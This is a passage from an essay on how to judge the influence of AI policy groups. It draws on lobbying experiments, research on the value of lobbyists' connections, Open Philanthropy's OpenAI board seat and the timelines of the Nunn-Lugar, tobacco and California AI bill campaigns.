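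### Why the results differ

Three emails apparently changed votes in New Hampshire, while a series of personal briefings in the South had no measurable effect. The main reason is probably who was speaking. An email from a voter shows that somebody with a vote in the next election cares about the bill, which no research report can show. A later experiment by Yan (2020), which Camp and colleagues summarise, is consistent with this. A call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

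The experiments also measured different things. A legislator who is present for a vote usually has to choose a side, but can ignore a request to tweet without consequence. The content of the bills was also largely settled by the time the lobbyists got in touch. One legislator replied to a lobbyist, "I am on board and talking to our Higher Ed Chair." This was a very favorable reply, but it would not count in the results unless the legislator also tweeted.

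Both of the college lobbyist's experiments tested something narrower than whether lobbying works. All the legislators got an email asking them to tweet their support, and chance decided only whether a page of research came with it. *Writing Your Representatives* raises the objection that one or two contacts can't test lobbying, because its value is supposed to come from long relationships. This is fair, but the lobbyists in these experiments did have such relationships. The experiments show that one more piece of information added little to those relationships, but they can't show what the relationships themselves were worth, because the lobbyist had them with legislators in both groups.

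The setting may matter too. Grose and colleagues (2022, also described by Camp and colleagues) had lobbyists approach legislative staff about an education budget item. Taking the staffer to dinner raised the legislator's public support by 12 points, but the same approach in the capitol building did not. If that result holds up, some of a lobbyist's influence comes from something other than expertise or a threat from voters, and a think tank can't get that influence by writing a memo.

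The early effects may also have been partly luck. Small experiments tend to attract notice when chance has exaggerated their results, and two experiments aren't enough to tell whether that happened here.

### What clients pay for connections

Researchers can't randomly assign personal connections to officials, so economists have looked for events that end them. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by 24%. The fall was immediate and lasting, and it was larger if the senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees. The senator's departure didn't change what the lobbyists knew about policy, so clients had presumably been paying the missing 24% for the connection.

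*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) compared the value of lobbyists' connections with that of their expertise, using campaign donations as a sign of which politicians they knew. When a politician moved to a committee with a different subject, the lobbyists connected to that politician tended to take up the new subject, which we would not expect if they were selling expertise in the old one. The study also found some experts to whom politicians of both parties listened, but connections raised lobbyists' earnings more consistently than expertise did.

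These are the best reasons to think that relationships with officials are worth something, since companies don't usually keep paying for things they consider worthless. But lobbying revenue is the price of access, and a price doesn't measure influence. Say a company would gain $100 million from a tax change and believes that a meeting with the right senator would raise its chance of getting the change by one percentage point. The most it would pay for the meeting is:

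0.01 × $100 million = $1 million

A company that believes a meeting with an official is worth $1 million would pay up to that much for it, even if the meeting has no effect. If several lobbyists can arrange the same meeting, competition may push the price down to $50,000, even if the meeting really is worth $1 million to the company. Clients also pay lobbyists for other things, such as early news of what a committee is planning, or being able to tell their board that they tried.

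Researchers use revenue partly because American law makes lobbyists disclose it, while records that connect lobbying to results are scarce. Butler and Miller (2022) note in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* that few legislatures systematically publish which groups lobbied on which bill. Few studies show a relationship between lobbying and the final outcome of bills.

Price is an even worse guide to the effect of non-profit AI policy groups. A company that hires a lobbyist to seek a tax change will at least find out whether it got the change, and can hire someone else if it didn't. A donor who pays for a think tank's meetings doesn't attend them or receive the benefit. A large budget shows that donors believe in the group, but they may know little more about its effect than anyone else.

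### Helping legislators who already agree

In the invented legislature at the start, the lobbyist mostly met people who already supported the bill. Real lobbyists often do this too, which is puzzling if their job is to change minds. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, explain it by legislators' limited time. A legislator may care about dozens of issues but have enough staff to work on only a few. A lobbyist who shares one of the legislator's goals can supply policy information, news about who else supports a measure, and help with tasks such as drafting. The legislator then gets more done on that goal without changing their opinion.

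One can write this as a budget of effort. If an office has E hours to divide between two issues, and each unit of progress costs p₁ hours on the first and p₂ on the second, then the progress it can make, x₁ and x₂, has to satisfy:

p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ = E

A lobbyist who does some of the work on the first issue lowers p₁, the time the office needs for that issue. Suppose an office has 40 hours and wants to write an AI amendment that takes 20 and a wildfire bill that takes 30. It doesn't have time for both, and it prefers the wildfire bill. If a lobbyist brings a good draft of the amendment that the office can check in five hours, it can do both. The lobbyist would have no reason to take the draft to an opponent of the amendment, who wouldn't spend even five hours on it.

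Access is a poor sign of persuasion. If lobbyists seek out legislators who already agree with them, and legislators prefer visitors who can help them, meetings and agreement will go together even when no meeting changes a view. It can also be hard to trace a changed view to its source. Scholars Strategy Network's *How Do Lobbyists Influence Bills in State Legislatures?* points out that legislators hear from staff, constituents, the media and each other as well as from interest groups.

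But a subsidy can still be influence, because the AI amendment would not have existed without the lobbyist. The lobbyist in the example deserves some credit for the amendment, despite not having convinced the legislator.

The theory might also explain why Camp and colleagues found so little. Random assignment makes their results trustworthy, but it also prevents lobbyists from choosing whom to help. A research report that would save an ally a day's work is of no use to a legislator with other priorities. But the same results would appear if the lobbyists' information were useless to everyone. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring work inside offices, such as the hours staff spend on a bill, which votes and tweets don't record.

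Not all lobbying can be subsidy, either. Three short emails from voters gave New Hampshire legislators no help with their work, but if Bergan's estimate is right, they changed votes.

### Fifty to seventy meetings about AI

Akash, then at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, went to Washington in May and June 2023 and had about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff. Akash had done little policy work before and got many of the meetings by sending a mass email to staff who handled technology. Akash and hath discuss the meetings in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong.

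Most of the people Akash met were legislative assistants and legislative correspondents, and a few were more senior legislative directors. In Kalla and Broockman's study, offices mostly offered meetings with staff at similar levels to people they knew only as constituents. Akash still got an impressive number of meetings for a newcomer, but attributed this largely to timing, because AI was a hot subject, few staffers knew much about it, and they were grateful to anyone who would explain what a large language model was.

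Akash thought the meetings went well but was cautious about the evidence, because staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and won't tell them a meeting was a waste of time. But some staffers introduced Akash to colleagues or shared their offices' drafts, and two members of Congress met Akash through such introductions. About a tenth of the offices were thinking of introducing AI legislation or playing a central part in someone else's. Akash counted roughly four staffers, one Republican and three Democrats, who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help with a bill.

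A commenter who had tried AI policy work in Washington in 2018 was less impressed. The account left out congressional committees, although almost everything in Congress except elections and calls from constituents centers on them and their chairs. By the commenter's estimate, a fifth of the members hold more than 80% of the power, and the least powerful half are the easiest to meet. Those members' staff are there to see as many people as possible and make them feel heard, and some are good at pretending to listen.

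Akash agreed that committees were extremely important. A bill normally has to get through one before the full House or Senate can debate it, and the chair decides which bills the committee discusses. The commenter based the percentages on impressions and admitted that power might have moved to party leaders or technology lobbyists instead. But the complaint fits CREDO's experience. As a group of constituents, CREDO could get a meeting with over 40% of offices, but it hardly ever saw anyone senior. To judge Akash's trip, one would want to know how many of the meetings were with the offices of committee chairs or party leaders, which the total doesn't show.

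The help the staffers wanted looks a lot like Hall and Deardorff's subsidy. Many found the risk of extinction plausible and some were already worried, though Akash had expected people to dismiss it as science fiction. They were glad someone else was working on it and had no plans to do so themselves. Persuading them further would not have helped much, because they already agreed and had perhaps a hundred other priorities. Many asked whether Akash had draft legislation. Akash didn't, but would bring some if doing it again.

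Another commenter thought they knew of someone who had been gaining influence inside the government but left to do research because people working on AI governance had so little to ask the government for. This is a single, half-remembered case, but it shows how access can go unused. Akash later helped draft legislation for a new group, the Center for AI Policy, and introduced its founder to several of the friendly staffers. A few allies with a draft bill probably have a better chance of influencing policy than someone who has had 60 pleasant conversations.

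Akash thought most of the trip's impact probably came from finding those allies and starting relationships with them. The commenter also thought this mattered more than raising AI risk with busy staff. But Akash didn't claim that the relationships had already changed a law, and warned that good relationships with important people don't necessarily lead to impact. Before the trip, Akash had helped draft CAIS's one-sentence public statement on extinction risk, and considered it more than 100 times as impactful as many other things Akash had done. The figure is a guess, but it's striking that Akash rated a public statement so highly just after spending two months on private meetings.

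### Private advice to a few senior officials

Readers can't safely conclude from Camp and colleagues that private advice doesn't work, or from the revenue studies that it does. All the experiments on votes and public positions involved many state legislators at a time, while the most valuable AI policy work may involve a minister's adviser or the person drafting a regulation.

There are too few senior officials to test this with an experiment. Suppose a group could brief three of six senior advisers, chosen at random, and all three then recommended its proposal while none of the others did. There are 20 ways to choose three people from six, so even if the briefings had no effect, there would be a one in 20 chance of having picked exactly the three supporters. Even this, the strongest possible result, would only just meet the usual threshold for statistical significance. In France, where CeSIA's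 co-founder thinks that two or three people in the executive matter most for AI, no result could meet it. The advisers would also talk to each other, so a briefing for one might affect them all.

No sensible group would leave half of the most important officials unbriefed for an experiment. In the college lobbyist's first experiment, the researchers left out a handful of party leaders because the lobbyist needed to be sure of reaching them. The trade association's experiment also excluded party leaders, along with the holders of key committee posts. The null results therefore apply only to ordinary members, not to the people lobbyists most need to reach.

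In these experiments, unrequested expert information had little or no measurable effect on the average legislator's public position, even when a well-connected advocate delivered it in person. So when a group says that an unrequested memo changed a senior official's mind, it's reasonable for an evaluator to start out doubtful. There is less reason for doubt if the official asked for the memo, since they probably intended to use it. The experiments could also have missed large but rare effects. If one briefing in a hundred changed a legislator's position, the average effect would be one percentage point, which is smaller than any of the standard errors in the first three experiments.

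Bergan's results transfer less well to appointed advisers, who have no voters to fear. Whatever made the New Hampshire emails work would have to reach an adviser through a minister who does face voters. The staffer in the South is a closer match for an AI fellow in a Senate office, since both work inside a legislature. If legislators trust such people more than lobbyists, placing a fellow may influence them more than sending a delegation. But the staffer was nonpartisan, and a fellow whose salary comes from a funder with a known view on AI might not get the same trust.

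The nuclear security programme of 1991 fits the subsidy account rather well. If Senators Nunn and Lugar were already working on a similar scheme, as Carter recounts, he may not have needed to persuade anyone. He contributed analysis and drafting when two powerful senators wanted to act and had little time. Drafts, dates and the senators' staff could provide some evidence of how much his help mattered.

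## When is a relationship worth what it costs?

When Akash left Washington in 2023, he had relationships with about four congressional staffers who cared about extinction risk, but no bill for them to work on. These were instrumental relationships, built for what they might later make possible. Much of insider work is building relationships like these. A group gets to know a minister's adviser now because the adviser may be drafting a regulation in two years. Until then, the relationship is the only result of the group's work.

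### A relationship as an option

In finance, an option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell something later at an agreed price. The holder pays for it in advance and may never use it. A relationship with an official works in much the same way, except that the official hasn't promised anything. Its value over a year is roughly:

value = P(occasion) × P(contact acts) × gain − upkeep

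P(occasion) is the chance that something the contact could help with comes up that year. P(contact acts) is the chance that the contact then does something they wouldn't have done without the relationship. The gain is what that action is worth to the group, and upkeep is everything the group spends or gives up to stay on good terms.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A group spends $50,000 a year on staff time to keep up with an adviser. Each year there is a 10% chance of an occasion, a 20% chance that the adviser would then act, and a gain that the group values at $5 million:

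0.10 × 0.20 × $5 million − $50,000 = $50,000

The relationship is worth having, but if the adviser is merely polite and would act only 5% of the time, the group loses $25,000 a year on it.

Quiet years don't help the group work out which kind of adviser it has, because both kinds answer emails and meet for coffee. Either kind has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of going five years without an occasion to act. If the group first thought the two kinds were equally likely, it should still think so after five quiet years and $250,000. Even an occasion to act may provide little evidence. If the adviser acts, the chance that the relationship is a good one rises from 50% to 80%. If the adviser doesn't act, which is more likely with either kind, the chance only falls to 46%.

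A group that never asks its contacts for anything has even less evidence of what those relationships are worth. It may be saving their goodwill for something important, or they may not take any request from it seriously. Outsiders can't tell which, and the group itself may not know. It also has a reason not to find out, because it can report "a good relationship with the ministry" to its donors every year until the ministry refuses a request.

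Contacts also leave. With the numbers above, an adviser who stays for three years has a 73% chance of leaving before any occasion arises. Charbel-Raphael considers this one of the strongest objections to focusing on the executive, as CeSIA does in France. Access to the executive depends on who is in the cabinet this year and will probably disappear on election day, while work with legislatures and the public is slower but lasts longer.

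### What the upkeep includes

Relationships take staff time to maintain, but they also discourage criticism, which may be the larger problem. Karnofsky described this from the funder's side in a podcast interview, *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). People who want money are afraid to criticise him, he said, so he could be making a mistake and never hear about it. Groups that want something from an official have the same reason to keep quiet, and if they do, the official loses the frank advice that was supposed to make them useful.

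Some groups avoid whole subjects. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, describes a dinner with an elected official. He had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but their boldest remark was that future AIs might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping everyone out, starting in perhaps three years. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that policy groups are this cautious because they act as if policymakers have heard of the extinction risk and need persuading, and so worry too much about looking respectable. He thinks most policymakers have never heard of the risk.

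It's hard to say how much policy actors lose by being cautious. Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals to endorse their very blunt book on AI extinction. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. A cautious adviser would have predicted a worse response. But praising a book is much easier than backing a bill, and most elected officials declined to comment. At the time of writing, none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would do so in public.

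Soares also disagreed with a friend about SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. The friend, who had helped write it, concluded that a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary industry regulation, because people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports. Both explanations fit the veto, which Soares admits didn't settle the argument.

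Groups can also lend credibility to policies they oppose. In *The Real Sycophancy Problem*, Leicht describes how AI policy groups changed their language to suit the Trump administration after the 2024 election, with many talking for months about beating China. The administration then used the same talk of winning the AI race to justify scrapping the Biden-era limits on exporting AI chips, a decision that went against most of what these groups recommended. Leicht claims only that the groups helped make this justification sound normal, not that they caused the decision.

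Leicht also warns that courting one party makes it harder to work with the other. Officials notice when a group suddenly changes its politics, so it may lose its reputation for neutral expertise without gaining an ally, and the next administration will remember whose slogans it used. A policy group should drop proposals that could never pass, but one that thinks only about the current Congress will also drop proposals that might pass in the next. Leicht argues from examples and hasn't measured any of this. He accepts that groups whose positions really fit an administration's should take advantage of that.

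### The useful assistant

Charbel-Raphael at first went into meetings with prepared talking points and delivered them regardless of what the official needed, an approach he calls the "bazooka". He thinks it is acceptable in a parliament, where there are hundreds of members to try, but risky in an executive, where the few people who matter all know each other. CeSIA increasingly uses what he calls the "useful assistant" approach. Its staff find out what an official is working on that month, send a short note about it and make introductions, even if the subject isn't CeSIA's main concern. Weeks or months later, the official calls with a question closer to that concern. By then they trust each other, and CeSIA can deliver its real message.

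Much of this help is political cover. In a typical memo, the official reads that a measure is safe to back because another official document already uses the same wording. CeSIA's opinion poll, in which French people supported red lines for AI by nine to one, also provides political cover.

The reader from French AI circles who worried about poor private work also thought this approach rewards flattery. An adviser who wants to stay trusted has a reason not to disturb the official with anything new, and may slow things down. The reader didn't want an adviser's standing to rest on political cover.

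In the original post, Charbel-Raphael had already conceded part of this. He wrote that at some point you have to say what you really believe and explain the risks, or you may become a sycophant. He also gave an example of CeSIA raising issues that officials had not considered. CeSIA worked on the questionnaire about safety practices that AI companies answer publicly under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, and made sure it covered whistleblower protection and the thresholds at which a model's risks become unreasonable.

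Another of his methods is for a group that can't be blunt with officials to invite them to an event where someone else will be. AI Safety Connect did this at events alongside the international AI summits, where guests heard from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks AI is almost certain to end in doom. Charbel-Raphael says some policymakers were shaken.

These methods answer part of the objection. The Hiroshima questions are better evidence than a promise to speak up later because anyone can read them, though the officials probably gave up little by adding a question. But a promise to speak up "at some point" has no deadline. The longer a group has worked on a relationship, the more it has to lose by speaking up, and it can always tell itself that a better moment will come.

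### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, a non-profit founded in 2015. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a closer partnership. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work jointly with one other member. Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but it based the case for the grant on the partnership. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

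Working closely with OpenAI was a large-scale way for Open Philanthropy to keep its options open. Open Philanthropy found it very hard to plan ten or more years ahead, and expected the relationship to help it react to whatever happened. It also thought that if transformative AI came within about 20 years, OpenAI would quite likely have far more influence than organisations that only studied the risks. It was right that OpenAI would be important.

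In the announcement, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It also said it had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading laboratories largely on the views of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked for the organisation it was about to fund. Readers could take these disclosed ties into account, but the advice still wasn't independent.

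Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest. Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had left OpenAI and helped launch Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy before moving to CSET, joined the board the same year. She and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and a director since 2018, were among the four directors who dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its biggest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

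In 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the non-profit and moved its staff there. In *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, Chan Loui, a non-profit specialist, pointed out that this gave the employees a financial interest in the company and left few people to stand up for the non-profit. The directors still had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make the dismissal last.

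Critics of the grant argue that the influence it bought failed when it was needed, and that the partnership gave OpenAI a reputation for safety and encouraged people to work there. Defenders reply that Altman might well have stayed out, a plausible outcome according to prediction markets at the time, and that the critics would then have judged the grant's effect on governance very differently. Some people think that a seat on that board was worth buying for $30 million and that the mistake was losing it.

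It's even less clear what the seat achieved in the years before the dismissal. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant who had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky wrote that he had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to think about them. The participant gave no example of a decision he had changed, was unsure what could be made public for legal reasons, and said it's hard to establish what difference anyone makes on a board. Before the dismissal, Karnofsky said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the seat had been meant to help with governance at a crucial early time. He agreed that speeding up AI was bad, other things being equal, but thought OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents.

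The participant who had spoken to Karnofsky was effectively certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant, probably by raising money and creating the for-profit company sooner, or by getting more from its original donors. Another participant compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million each, where each ball has a 1% chance of being a breakthrough big enough to attract large investors. On those numbers, $30 million would give a laboratory with no other money a 26% chance of a breakthrough, but would raise the chance only from 87% to 90% for a laboratory that could already afford 200 draws. The first participant thought the urn was a bad analogy because investors will also pay for a good story and smaller successes.

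OpenAI already existed and had other donors, so the grant probably didn't decide whether it survived. But if OpenAI could have managed without the money, it also had less reason to listen to the director who came with it. The same participant recalled that Altman's invitation was friendly, with no hard feelings if Open Philanthropy said no.

The dismissal is some evidence against capture, in which a group cares more about keeping a relationship than about its purpose. Toner and McCauley used their power in the way that risked the most, and they lost their seats. The dismissal is weaker evidence on whether the grant was a sensible bet in 2017, since even a good option can fail the one time somebody uses it.

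People from that circle still have a place at OpenAI. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, says it has appointed Christiano to its board, where he will also support its safety committee. There is little reason to credit the grant for this, because Christiano already worked at OpenAI in 2017 and has since worked on AI safety in government. His independence may matter more than his contacts, because most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company that the foundation is supposed to hold to its mission. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reported that this overlap worries watchdog groups.

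### Telling an asset from capture

A captured group may have as many meetings with officials, and as warm references from them, as a group with real influence. An evaluator therefore needs evidence that a captured group could rarely provide.

One sign that a group's standing with an official is probably worth something is that the official has done something difficult for it, such as finding money for its proposal, quarrelling with another ministry over it or reversing a public position. Meetings, panel invitations and friendly quotations are weaker signs because they take an official almost no effort. Refusals are informative too, because a group whose contacts have agreed to everything for five years has probably asked only for what those contacts already wanted.

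Another good sign is a public disagreement that the relationship survived. If a group criticised a ministry by name and the ministry still asked for its advice six months later, the group was willing to criticise the ministry openly, and the ministry valued the group for more than its praise. As a mild example, Open Philanthropy wrote in the OpenAI announcement that it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the text before publication. But Open Philanthropy also said that it no longer knew of any clear disagreement, so the criticism was fairly safe. Criticism of a decision that OpenAI was about to make would have been a better test.

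An evaluator can also compare what the group and the official said before and after they became close. If the group's positions moved towards the official's and the official's didn't move, it's reasonable to suspect capture. The group may have changed its mind, but then it should be able to say what new evidence persuaded it. When the official leaves, the evaluator can check whether the successor contacts the group. If the group has to start again from nothing, its tie was to one person, even if that person was useful.

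Funders can ask for some of this evidence in advance. Open Philanthropy did so in 2017 by listing questions for later reviews, including whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did. A group could also give its donor a list of the decisions by an official it works with that it would publicly object to. That would put some limit on how long the group could put off objecting. If public criticism would end the relationship, the donor can ask to see a dated email in which the group told the official something unwelcome before the decision.

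## How long should one wait before judging?

An evaluator with good evidence about a group still has to choose when to judge it. A food bank feeds people every week, so a bad year shows within the year. A policy group can work well for ten years without a new law resulting, or work badly and happen to be involved when a law passes.

### Why policy moves in jumps

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known explanation in a 1984 book on how issues reach the US government's agenda. Officials notice problems, specialists work out proposals, and politics shifts with elections and the public mood. These three processes are mostly independent. Big changes become possible when officials are worried about a problem, somebody has a workable proposal for it, and the politics allow it, which Kingdon called a policy window. A crisis or an election often opens one, and it tends to close quickly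 as attention moves on. Advocates can rarely open a window themselves, though they can have a proposal ready for when one opens.

In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Teles and Schmitt compare two American campaigns. After failing badly in the early 1990s, health reformers spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research, coalitions and media work, and settled most of the technical problems before the 2008 election. Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010. Climate campaigners worked for over a decade on cap and trade, which limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits to emit. They had large businesses on their side, a single agreed policy and an Oscar-winning film with a former vice president, but their bill never reached the Senate floor.

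Teles and Schmitt think the difference between the health and climate campaigns' results may have been mainly "dumb luck". If so, an evaluator in 2011 who rated the health campaign excellent and the climate campaign poor would mostly have been rating luck.

The comparison also looks different now. Congress passed a large climate law in 2022, built on tax credits instead of cap and trade, and cut many of the credits in 2025. The Affordable Care Act came within one Senate vote of partial repeal in 2017. Someone who judged both campaigns in 2023 would have seen two successes, though the climate law passed twelve years after the Affordable Care Act.

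### Twenty-three days, or eight years

The Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, which paid for dismantling Soviet weapons, looks like a very quick success for the foundations that funded Ash Carter's report. On 13 November 1991, Senator Nunn and Representative Les Aspin withdrew an earlier plan that combined humanitarian aid with help securing the weapons. Carter briefed Nunn and Lugar on 19 November and a group of 16 senators two days later. The Senate passed the new bill by 86 votes to 8 on 25 November, and President Bush signed it on 12 December, 23 days after the first briefing. According to *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis 2013), several senators who had opposed the first plan changed sides, and Nunn and Lugar had never seen Senate opinion change so abruptly.

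Kingdon's account fits well. A failed coup in Moscow that August had made the problem obvious, and Carter's team at Harvard had a proposal. The politics changed in November, when Nunn gained a respected Republican partner and the senators dropped most of what looked like charity. They presented the narrower bill as a "national security issue, not a foreign aid issue", as the Los Angeles Times reported at the time in *Funds Sought to Control Soviet ‘Loose Nukes’*.

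The Harvard study took six months, so an evaluator who starts counting there sees a result in well under a year. But the Carnegie Corporation, one of the funders, had started its programme on avoiding nuclear war in 1983. The MacArthur Foundation had given the Brookings Institution $5 million in 1989, which paid for much of the related research. Nunn traced his concern to 1975, when a guard at an American nuclear site in Germany slipped him a note asking him to visit the barracks, where he heard about guards on drugs. He told Russia Matters that he was at a conference in Budapest, sponsored by Carnegie as far as he could recall, when he heard about the coup. A strict reviewer of Carnegie's programme in 1990 would have found seven years of meetings and papers but no such law.

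The senators were already working on something similar, and Soskis thinks that without the foundations any such bill would almost certainly have come later. The grants may therefore mostly have made the bill come sooner. That mattered a great deal when the Soviet Union had only weeks left, but an evaluator could easily miss it twenty years later, because by then an early bill and a slightly later one would look much the same.

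Waiting also reduces accuracy, because people forget. In a 1995 speech, Nunn placed the withdrawal of the first plan in late September, but the Los Angeles Times reported on 22 November 1991 that it had been dropped the week before. Carter and William Perry's later book dates the Senate vote to 28 November, which was Thanksgiving Day. If the people most involved got the main dates wrong within a decade, their memories of who persuaded whom may be no more reliable.

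The signing also did not settle whether the law had worked. In the same speech, Nunn answered complaints that the money was moving too slowly. *Nunn-Lugar Act*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the programme wasteful and a dangerous illusion. The programme later dismantled thousands of warheads, so the complaint about speed looks weaker now than it did in 1995.

### Five years of tobacco grants with little to show

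The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large American health funder, began its campaign against smoking in 1991. It had a new president and, according to Open Philanthropy's *BJS Tobacco Report* (2013), little experience in the field. It paid for research on which policies reduce smoking, trained young researchers, supported state coalitions and created an advocacy group, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

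By 1993 the programme was spending about $20 million a year. But according to Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*, policy and smoking rates don't seem to have moved much until after 1996. A board that insisted on results within five years would have had good reason to stop funding it. The foundation carried on and eventually spent about $700 million. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Campaigning Against Tobacco* recounts that in 1998 the cigarette companies settled lawsuits brought by state governments for billions of dollars. The companies raised their prices, and many states later raised tobacco taxes and banned smoking indoors.

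Chaloupka (2011) estimated that by 2010 the higher prices and the smoke-free laws had reduced the number of smokers by about 5.3 million but had prevented only 60,451 deaths. He projected that they would prevent 2,094,112 deaths by 2063. The gap is so wide because when someone quits smoking at 30, the death they avoid would usually have come at 60 or 70.

These are the effects of the policies, whoever deserves the credit for them. But suppose, just to see what the date does, that the foundation's $700 million had bought all of it:

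judged in 2010: $700 million / 60,451 ≈ $11,600 per death prevented

judged in 2063: $700 million / 2,094,112 ≈ $330 per death prevented

If the foundation deserves only a tenth of the credit, both costs are ten times as high, but the first is still about 35 times the second. Nineteen years after the programme began, less than 3% of the projected benefit had been realised. The 2063 figure is a forecast, though, and presumably depends on the taxes and bans staying in place.

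The starting date is debatable too. Bridgespan's *Audacious Philanthropy* reports that the share of Americans who believed smoking causes cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968, and that by 1992 more than 500 towns and cities had rules to protect non-smokers. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation joined a movement that was already decades old. An independent assessment it commissioned concluded that nobody could firmly allocate a fair share of the credit, according to the foundation's *The Tobacco Campaigns* (2011).

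The nuclear study and the tobacco programme date from the same year, but only one would have passed a fixed five-year review. Both are famous successes, so we can't use them to estimate how often a programme with no results after five years goes on to achieve something. Most such programmes probably don't. Teles and Schmitt think even well-designed and well-funded campaigns usually fail.

### California at four dates

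AI policy has a shorter history, but judgments of it have already changed. California state senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, the AI safety bill whose veto divided Nate Soares and his friend. He then wrote SB 53, a narrower law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers.

| Date of judgement | Latest event | How the effort looks |
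|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September | A defeat |
| December 2024 | The bill's opponents had organised | A defeat that may make the next attempt harder |
| October 2025 | Newsom signed SB 53 in September | A partial success, a year late |
| November 2026 | San Francisco elected Wiener to Congress | A law in force, and its author in a position to seek a federal one |

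The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. The Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026) describes a prolific legislator known for his work on issues including housing and transgender rights, so voters had many other reasons to choose him. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost his congressional primary the same year, as NDTV Profit reported. The table may also need more rows later, since Congress could pass a federal law that overrides SB 53.

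The December 2024 row is based on *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024), which argued that safety advocates tried to do too much with the policy window that opened when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They sought rules for dangers that had not yet appeared, so the costs would come before any benefits. In Leicht's account, they also frightened some officials about AI-designed pathogens, then lost credibility when evidence suggested that the current risk was limited. In California, their opponents had come to know each other while fighting one bill and would be quicker to fight the next.

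Some of this held up well. Leicht wrote that President Biden's executive order on AI was at risk, and President Trump revoked it seven weeks later. The opponents did organise, and by 2026 they had one of the best-funded single-issue campaign groups in the country. But the next California bill still passed within ten months.

SB 53 doesn't refute Leicht's main claim, however. He doubted that the advocacy had made governments much more likely to pass comprehensive safety legislation by about 2028. SB 53 is mostly a transparency law, and 2028 hasn't come. Leicht would also have preferred advocates to spend the first window building institutions such as the AI safety institutes. Nobody can observe how that would have turned out, and SB 53 coming after SB 1047 doesn't prove that the first bill helped the second. Perhaps the veto fight made a milder bill look reasonable to the governor, or perhaps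 he would already have signed one in 2024.

### Wins that did not last

Evaluators can also declare success too early. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that, among many other things, required developers of the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the government. Groups that had worked on it could reasonably count it as a major success that year. The order may have done good while it was in force, but Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

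Companies can reverse themselves just as easily. In September 2023 Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy, which committed it to test its models for dangerous abilities and to pause if its safeguards weren't good enough. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause on its own unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

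The European Union kept its AI Act but delayed the act's duties on high-risk systems. The first of these duties would have applied from August 2026, but six days beforehand an amending law came into force that moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay doesn't count equally against everyone who worked on the act. Leicht writes that safety advocates had mainly pushed for its rules on general-purpose models, and those had already applied since August 2025.

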